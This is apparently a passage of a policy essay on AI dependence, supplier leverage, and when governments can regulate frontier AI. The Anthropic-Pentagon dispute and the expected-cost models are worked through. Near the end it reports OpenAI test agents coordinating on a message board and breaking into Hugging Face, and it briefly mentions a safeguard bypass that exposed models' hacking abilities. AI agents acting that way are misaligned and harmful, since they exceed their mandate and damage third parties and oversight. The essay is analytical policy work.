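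Anthropic was much less dependent on the contract. The $200 million was at most 1.4% of the company's annual revenue, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put at $14 billion. Cancelling the contract would therefore have been a weak threat. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported two stronger ones. Hegseth could declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force military contractors to stop using Claude too, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company adapt its model. The first threat resembles Australia's levy, because it moved the penalty from a small part of the company's business to a much larger one.

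According to Fortune (2026), Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk the same day.

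The government's dependence on Claude still showed for several weeks. The military kept using it in its war with Iran. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" to agreed wording, according to a court filing described in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff delayed replacing Claude because they expected a settlement, while others went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor it quoted estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

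The move went much faster. By 10 September, Michael said, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and Palantir's intelligence and targeting software had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and neither gave its cost. Even so, few cloud customers could replace a main supplier in under seven months.

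The speed was possible because rivals wanted the work. OpenAI reached an agreement within days of the break, and xAI also entered classified systems. By May the department had deals with eight AI developers that allowed all lawful uses. Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded" with one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The government had corrected the imbalance as Emerson described, by developing other suppliers.

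Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one of them unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority treated the military's reliance on AI as a reason to let it exclude a supplier, whereas Mehta had treated other companies' reliance on Google as a reason to spare Google a remedy.

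Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's report for DefenseScoop that month.

Dependence explains this dispute better than the other episodes, though its effects differed from what the theory of platform power would suggest. It kept the government talking for a while, but it also alarmed officials and led them to punish the supplier and find other suppliers. The war with Iran made a sudden cut-off more frightening. The case is a limited guide to consumer products, because a ministry can order its staff to change software, but millions of voters would still miss a favourite app if they lost it.

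Anthropic also regained some of its value to the government during the dispute. In the spring it developed Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the government drafted policies that would let agencies use it. Officials could replace Claude for most tasks within months, but they still wanted a new model that could do something rival models could not.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

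Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so a foreign government can cut off their supply even if the company wants to keep selling. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. Reports linked the order to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

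Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and Anthropic restored foreign access to Fable on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, firms that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and most had no right to compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

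Geopolitics explains this episode. Anthropic lost sales and gained no concession from the countries it cut off. Those countries learned that their access depended on Washington, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid offending the American government than to make concessions to OpenAI or Anthropic. Similarly, Canada ended its digital services tax because of a threat from Trump, not from Google.

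Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility persuaded Europe, an ally, to build its own system, Galileo. Frontier AI would be harder to copy. The cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run them.

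For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend guarantees of access, regional cooperation and open-weight models that run on domestic computers. Open-weight models would protect a country from US pressure but might expose it to pressure from China, which makes many of the best ones and could restrict future versions. The country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

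They also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failures still cause most successful cyberattacks. An interruption of less than three weeks is too short to show what a country would lose in a year. There is also little sign yet that countries without their own developers regulate AI more gently because they rely on foreign models. The EU depends heavily on American models but still applied its rules for general-purpose AI on time.

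### Is AI more like social media or cloud computing?

AI chatbots are easier to leave than social networks because a person can move from ChatGPT to Gemini without losing friends or persuading anyone else to move. Chatbot users also show little of the hostility to regulation that platform power requires. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that even among daily users, most want more regulation. The GPT-4o protests showed a loyalty similar to the kind social media companies have tried to mobilise, but they involved only a small share of users.

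For organisations, AI is closer to cloud computing. The Pentagon had to recertify its systems and rebuild software around another model, much as a company leaving Amazon's cloud must rewrite its programs. But the Pentagon moved about 90% of the classified work in little over six months, while fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change supplier in a year. These figures exaggerate how much easier AI is to replace, since the Pentagon acted under a presidential order and most cloud customers have no strong reason to move. Still, nearly every AI model takes instructions in ordinary language, which makes it easier to replace than a company's databases.

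AI may become harder to leave when customers buy it through their cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Claude alongside the storage and software their customers already use. A hospital might switch from Claude to ChatGPT in a week but remain tied to Microsoft, which would then have more leverage than either AI company.

So far, AI does not closely resemble social media or the cloud. AI companies have gained little bargaining power from users' dependence, because customers can usually switch to a competitor. They have gained more from governments' hopes of investment and fears of falling behind, which helped delay Europe's high-risk rules before most businesses covered by them had come to rely on AI.

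## When rules on frontier AI are feasible

If AI customers could always switch suppliers as easily as they can now, governments could wait to see how dangerous the technology becomes before passing strict rules. But dependence may grow, and AI may also become harder to control for reasons unrelated to its users.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) makes a detailed case for acting early. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, and is not the Jonathan Barnett who doubts that cloud customers are locked in. He examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must, and leaves open whether they should do so now.

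### How governments could lose the option

Barnett begins with a plan that governments might one day want to use. They would ban training runs, the computations that create a new model, above a set amount of computing power. To enforce the ban they would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and restrict research that would help developers get round the limit. Each country would let the others check. Barnett then lists 15 developments that could make the plan unworkable and judges how hard each would be to reverse. They fall into four groups:

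| Group | What could go wrong | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to find, or their owners learn to fool the monitors | Difficult, though governments could repair weak monitoring |
| Training limits | Developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips, or with chips scattered across many sites | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A company trains or releases a model capable of causing a catastrophe | Almost impossible |
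| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies gain influence, or rival states refuse inspections | Reversible or difficult |

Barnett places societal dependence in the political group and rates it "difficult" to reverse. He expects the most visible downsides of restraint to grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, even if the danger of carrying on is greater. He also says dependence makes three other problems worse: the development of dangerous models, their release, and the political influence of AI companies.

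Dependence makes restraint more expensive, whereas the technical developments could make it impossible, which may be why he does not rate dependence "almost impossible" to reverse. Organisations can reduce their dependence if they are willing to pay for it, as the Pentagon did when it moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude in little over six months. But nobody can make researchers forget a cheaper way to train a model, and a country cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted a model. The weights of the leading open models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips.

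The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training how capable a model will be. He takes this ignorance as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would have supported acting in any earlier year, so a government cannot use it to decide how much precaution to take.

### Rules on future models and rules on present ones

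Barnett's plan would stop new training above the limit but let existing models keep running, partly to make the plan less difficult politically. A company that used an AI model to process invoices before the ban could keep doing so afterward.

Suppose today's AI is worth 100 a year to a firm and next year's would be worth 130. A ban on new training would deny the firm a gain of 30, while a recall of all today's models would take away the 100 it already has. The political difference is probably larger. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. By that estimate, the recall would feel more than six times as bad as the ban.

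History also suggests that governments can restrain research more easily than products in use. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms while experts assessed whether a modified organism might escape and spread. The experiments then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control was possible despite great uncertainty because the researchers formed a small, close community that relied heavily on public money. There were also no customers to object. Frontier training is similar in some ways, since a few companies do it at a few sites and nobody yet uses the product. But those companies fund the training themselves, and their investors expect it to continue.

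The distinction holds only while existing models are safe enough to keep in use. If a deployed model proved catastrophically dangerous, a government would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips to train but only a few to run. Officials would therefore have to supervise very small clusters and take away something people already used. A government that acts before such a model exists can restrict future models instead of ordering a recall. For a government worried about dependence, this is Barnett's best argument for acting early.

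### Which rules take most from present users

The same test can rank the main proposals for regulating frontier AI. The table starts with the rule that would take least from the people who use AI now:

| Rule | What present users would lose | Who else would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of safety plans and incidents | Nothing | Companies, mildly |
| Independent audits | Nothing, unless an audit leads to a ban | Companies that want to protect trade secrets |
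| Licences for new models | Nothing they already have, though new models may arrive later | Companies, and officials who fear falling behind |
| Limits on training | Nothing they already have, though improvement slows or stops | Investors, chipmakers and officials who fear China |
| Liability for harm | Some features, or low prices, if developers avoid risky uses | Companies and insurers |
| Recall of a deployed model | Whatever it does better than the nearest substitute | Nearly every customer |

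Licences and limits on training are much stricter than liability for most companies, but present users have more to fear from liability because it can remove a product without any official ordering it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how this happened in the United States by the 1980s. Courts had made it easier to sue manufacturers, and insurers could no longer predict their payouts. Vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns struggled to buy insurance at any price. Congress eventually set up a separate compensation scheme to keep vaccines on sale.

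The laws that American states have passed come from the top of the table. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which relied on lawsuits in addition to rules like these. This pattern fits the table's ranking, but the rules that take least from users also tend to be the cheapest for companies, so lobbying would lead to the same result.

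Limits on training help distinguish between the two explanations, because they take nothing from present users but burden the companies heavily. If dependence were the main obstacle, such limits would be fairly easy to pass, yet no legislature has passed one. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a September hearing named competition with China as the obstacle. Neither side of their argument was about what users would lose. Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

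Emergency shutdown powers might seem to contradict the ranking, because they amount to a recall and have support in both parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. California's governor published a plan in November that would give the state a similar power, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

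Passing a law that lets officials recall an AI model takes nothing from anybody. Dependence matters when an official wants to use that power, because hospitals and banks may be relying on the model by then. A recall would be easier if only one company's model were dangerous and customers could switch to another, and hardest if every leading model had the same flaw. Legislators could make recalls easier by requiring essential services to have a second supplier, or a way to work without AI, before an emergency.

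### The case for waiting

Rules written early may regulate the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶. Caputo (2025) explains the assumption behind both thresholds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. For several years, developers had improved models mainly by using more data and chips for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Regulators could therefore identify the most powerful models by counting calculations.

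Developers then found another way to improve models, training them further to reason through problems and letting them work longer on each question. Ball points out that many thresholds would have missed the first of these reasoning models, even though they were among the most capable in the world.

Thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would fall below the European threshold in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Ball adds that smaller firms training ordinary models would eventually exceed a threshold meant for the leading firms.

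This evidence counts against writing a fixed compute threshold into law, but it also suggests that governments have only a limited time in which limits on training could work. The EU AI Act partly addresses the problem with a fixed threshold, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much compute its training used and must keep the criteria up to date. Ball would regulate the companies that build frontier models instead of the models, since the companies change less often.

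Ball also opposes a central regulator. He expects one to depend on the companies for expertise and so defer to them, which is a common worry. He has a less common worry that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens, could press the regulator to make AI less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its answers. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable agency, since it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on chips, even though those controls have support in both parties.

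He proposes private governance instead. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check compliance, and a developer could choose to join one. If the developer met the standard, people harmed by its customers' misuse of a model could not sue the developer. The bodies would compete, so a country could try several approaches at once.

A voluntary scheme takes nothing from users and would be quick to set up. But developers would join only if they faced a credible threat of lawsuits, and companies allowed to choose their own overseer could pick a lenient one. Ball promises safeguards against this. His doubts about public money look well founded. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion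 for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. Unlike Ball, she concludes that an expert agency with its own source of income is needed.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, following the White House Accord, a task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors resemble the private overseers Ball proposed, but the developers are not getting the legal protection he wanted to offer in return.

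### Acting now or waiting, in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspected danger has a 0.2 chance of being real and would cause a harm of 100 if it is. A rule that costs society 15 would prevent that harm completely. A government that waits will learn whether the danger is real before any harm occurs, and will pass the rule only if it is. But with probability q, it will by then be unable to pass the rule, because the companies have become too powerful or the technology can no longer be controlled.

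Acting now costs 15 whatever the truth turns out to be. If the government waits and the danger is not real, it pays nothing. If the danger is real, it pays 15 when it can still pass the rule and suffers 100 when it cannot. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.2 × [15 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 3 + 17q

Waiting is cheaper until this reaches 15, which happens when q is about 0.71. The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

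| Chance that the danger is real | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now is cheaper if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.25 + 12.75q | 1 (never) |
| 0.2 | 3 + 17q | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 + 25.5q | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 + 42.5q | 0.18 |

Two people can thus agree about how AI companies gain leverage and still disagree about when to act because one thinks the danger is more likely. The size of the harm matters too. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, acting now would be the better choice once q passed about 0.06, even if the chance of harm were 0.2. Someone who fears a catastrophe, as Barnett does, can therefore favor acting now without believing that governments will probably lose control.

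A low-cost preparatory step may be better than either acting now or waiting without preparing. Suppose q is 0.5, and a step costing 2 would cut it to 0.1. If the chance of danger is 0.2, the step lowers the expected cost of waiting from 11.5 to 6.7, including the cost of the step. If the chance is 0.5, the expected cost falls from 28.75 to 13.75, which is less than the 15 it costs to act now. The step lowers the expected cost of waiting whenever the chance of danger is above about 6%, so people who strongly disagree about the danger could agree to take it.

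Barnett's recommendations are mostly of this kind. He wants governments to locate AI chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, pay for research into monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. Some of these steps may have serious downsides. Ball argues that monitors built into chips would create a security weakness in every AI data centre and encourage other countries to develop their own chips. Reporting is easier to defend as a step with few downsides, especially as three states already require it.

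Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being free to decide differently later has value (summarised in *Metis AI*, 2026). This applies both to acting and to waiting, because a government that acts cannot recover the cost of an unnecessary rule, and one that waits may lose the chance to pass a necessary one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines a similar choice in business, comparing firms that adopt AI fully at once with firms that wait and firms that run a small trial. A trial is worthwhile only if it improves what the firm can do when it finally decides, and a preparatory rule is worthwhile only if it does the same for the government.

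The calculation leaves out several things that could change its result:

- It assumes that an early rule works. If a rule passed now had only a 60% chance of hitting the right target, acting now would cost 15 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 23. Waiting never costs more than 20, so waiting would always win. This puts Ball's and Caputo's objection into numbers.
- It assumes that the truth emerges before the harm does. If there were a one-in-four chance that a real danger struck without warning, acting now would win at q above 0.61 instead of 0.71.
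- It assumes that the rule costs the same later. Collingridge's account of entrenchment implies that it would cost more, which favours acting now.

Climate policy raises the same question of whether to act early or wait, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes research on it. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when they learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point. With realistic figures, early action is usually better. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, where both knowledge and the technology change quickly.

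### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could correct rather than try to predict better, since they are bound to make mistakes about new technologies. Croy explains that a decision is correctable when people notice a mistake quickly and can fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list several ways to achieve this. Society can keep more than one technology available so that it does not rely on any one of them, prefer projects with low fixed costs, build many small units instead of a few huge ones, and proceed in small steps.

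This flexibility costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to buy. Deciding requires predicting how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said was impossible. The calculation above suggests that a rough prediction may be enough. If the chance of danger is 0.2, a step that cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth up to 6.8, so a government that could get it for 2 would not need a precise estimate.

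Collingridge's advice conflicts with Barnett's in one respect. Barnett wants AI chips kept in a few large data centres, where governments can monitor them, and suggests that smaller customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. Collingridge distrusted such large, concentrated systems. Renting also makes customers more dependent on cloud companies, which already have more leverage over business customers than most AI developers do. The two sets of advice are compatible only if renters can switch suppliers easily.

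Four more recent tools put Collingridge's idea into practice, though each works only under certain conditions.

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only when some measurable event occurs, such as a model passing a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. Companies have less reason to fight a rule that does not yet bind them, and the legislature does not need to vote again when the danger appears. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. She also recommends default rules that apply automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which companies could not bury untreated waste unless the regulator had written standards for it, so delay hurt the companies instead of helping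 them. Rules triggered by measurable events depend on good tests, but Barnett says that current tests often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, limits the harm from a mistaken rule. Suppose that, if the danger proved unreal, the rule in the example would cost only 5 before it expired. Acting now would then cost 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is less than waiting once q exceeds about 0.24. But this assumes that the legislature renews the rule when needed. If renewal were as hard as passing the rule later would have been, acting now would cost 7 + 18q, which is always more than waiting. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and Congress let the ban lapse in 2004. A clause that keeps the rule in force unless the legislature repeals it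 gives up some flexibility but removes the need for renewal.

Portability, the right to take data and settings to a competitor, reduces what a country would lose by forcing out one supplier. It matters more for AI agents than for chatbots because agents are harder to replace. A rule passed while agents are new would be a small burden because few people have much to move.

Public capacity means that the government has enough of its own expertise and equipment to test models, question a company's claims and keep essential services running without the company. Such capacity reduces the company's information advantage and would help officials write better triggers. But it is the tool most vulnerable to the underfunding that Ball predicted.

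What a rule covers also affects whether a company can avoid it. Australia's levy on digital platforms worked better than its earlier code because a platform could not avoid the levy by removing news. For the same reason, an obligation that covers everything an AI company does is harder to avoid than one that covers a single model, which the company could rename, retire or withhold.

### Do accidents reopen the window?

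An accident may let a government pass rules that it could not pass before. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when public concern about a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, and that such moments are short. Advocates therefore need to have a proposal ready when such a moment arrives.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, is an example. A West German company began selling it in 1957. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, the drug had caused severe birth defects, mostly of the limbs, in more than 10,000 children around the world. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She could do this because of a law that Congress had passed in 1938, after a poisonous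 medicine killed about 100 people.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. In July the Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Both houses then passed a drug law without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October. It required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked and to get the agency's approval before selling it. Under the old law, an application took effect unless the agency objected in time. The scandal got Kefauver's bill through Congress, but without his measures on prices and patents, which did not address the public's alarm about safety.

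The law's treatment of older drugs shows how much harder it is to remove a product than to screen a new one. Congress told the agency to check whether drugs already on sale worked, which meant reviewing more than 3,000 of them and took into the 1980s. When the agency tried to remove Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics, its manufacturer went to court and many doctors objected. The agency eventually won, but it had not faced such resistance to screening new drugs.

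Other disasters have led to no law. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut in 2012, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Gun owners were numerous and well organised, and many saw the proposal as a threat to what they already had, even though it applied to future sales. Users may still resist a rule about the future if they believe it is a first step towards taking away what they own.

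The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the closest thing to such an event in AI. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told a Senate subcommittee that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Liu. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another evaluator, told the same hearing, "These are our warning shots."

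Legislators responded quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the shutdown bill on 23 July. In early September, two representatives proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Within days, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

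The bills also became stricter. The bipartisan June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A September Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would still have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills. All would let the government block dangerous models, one would require a licence before release, and none would override stronger state laws.

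The break-in probably explains part of this change, though the Democrats' victory in November and the companies' own calls for a slower pace must also have contributed. Congress has not yet passed a binding law, and was still considering drafts more than four months after the break-in. American drug reform took about three months from the newspaper story to the president's signature. But Kefauver had held hearings for more than two years before that scandal, and the drug agency already existed, while there was no comparable agency for AI. The break-in also had not visibly injured anyone, so voters had less reason to insist on a law.

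Waiting for an accident is a dangerous strategy, even if accidents make regulation politically possible again. It amounts to hoping that the accident will do much less harm than the harm it warns of, and thalidomide left thousands of children with missing or malformed limbs. A rule adopted after an AI accident may also come too late. Pharmacists could send thalidomide back to the manufacturer, but a government could not recover a dangerous model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.
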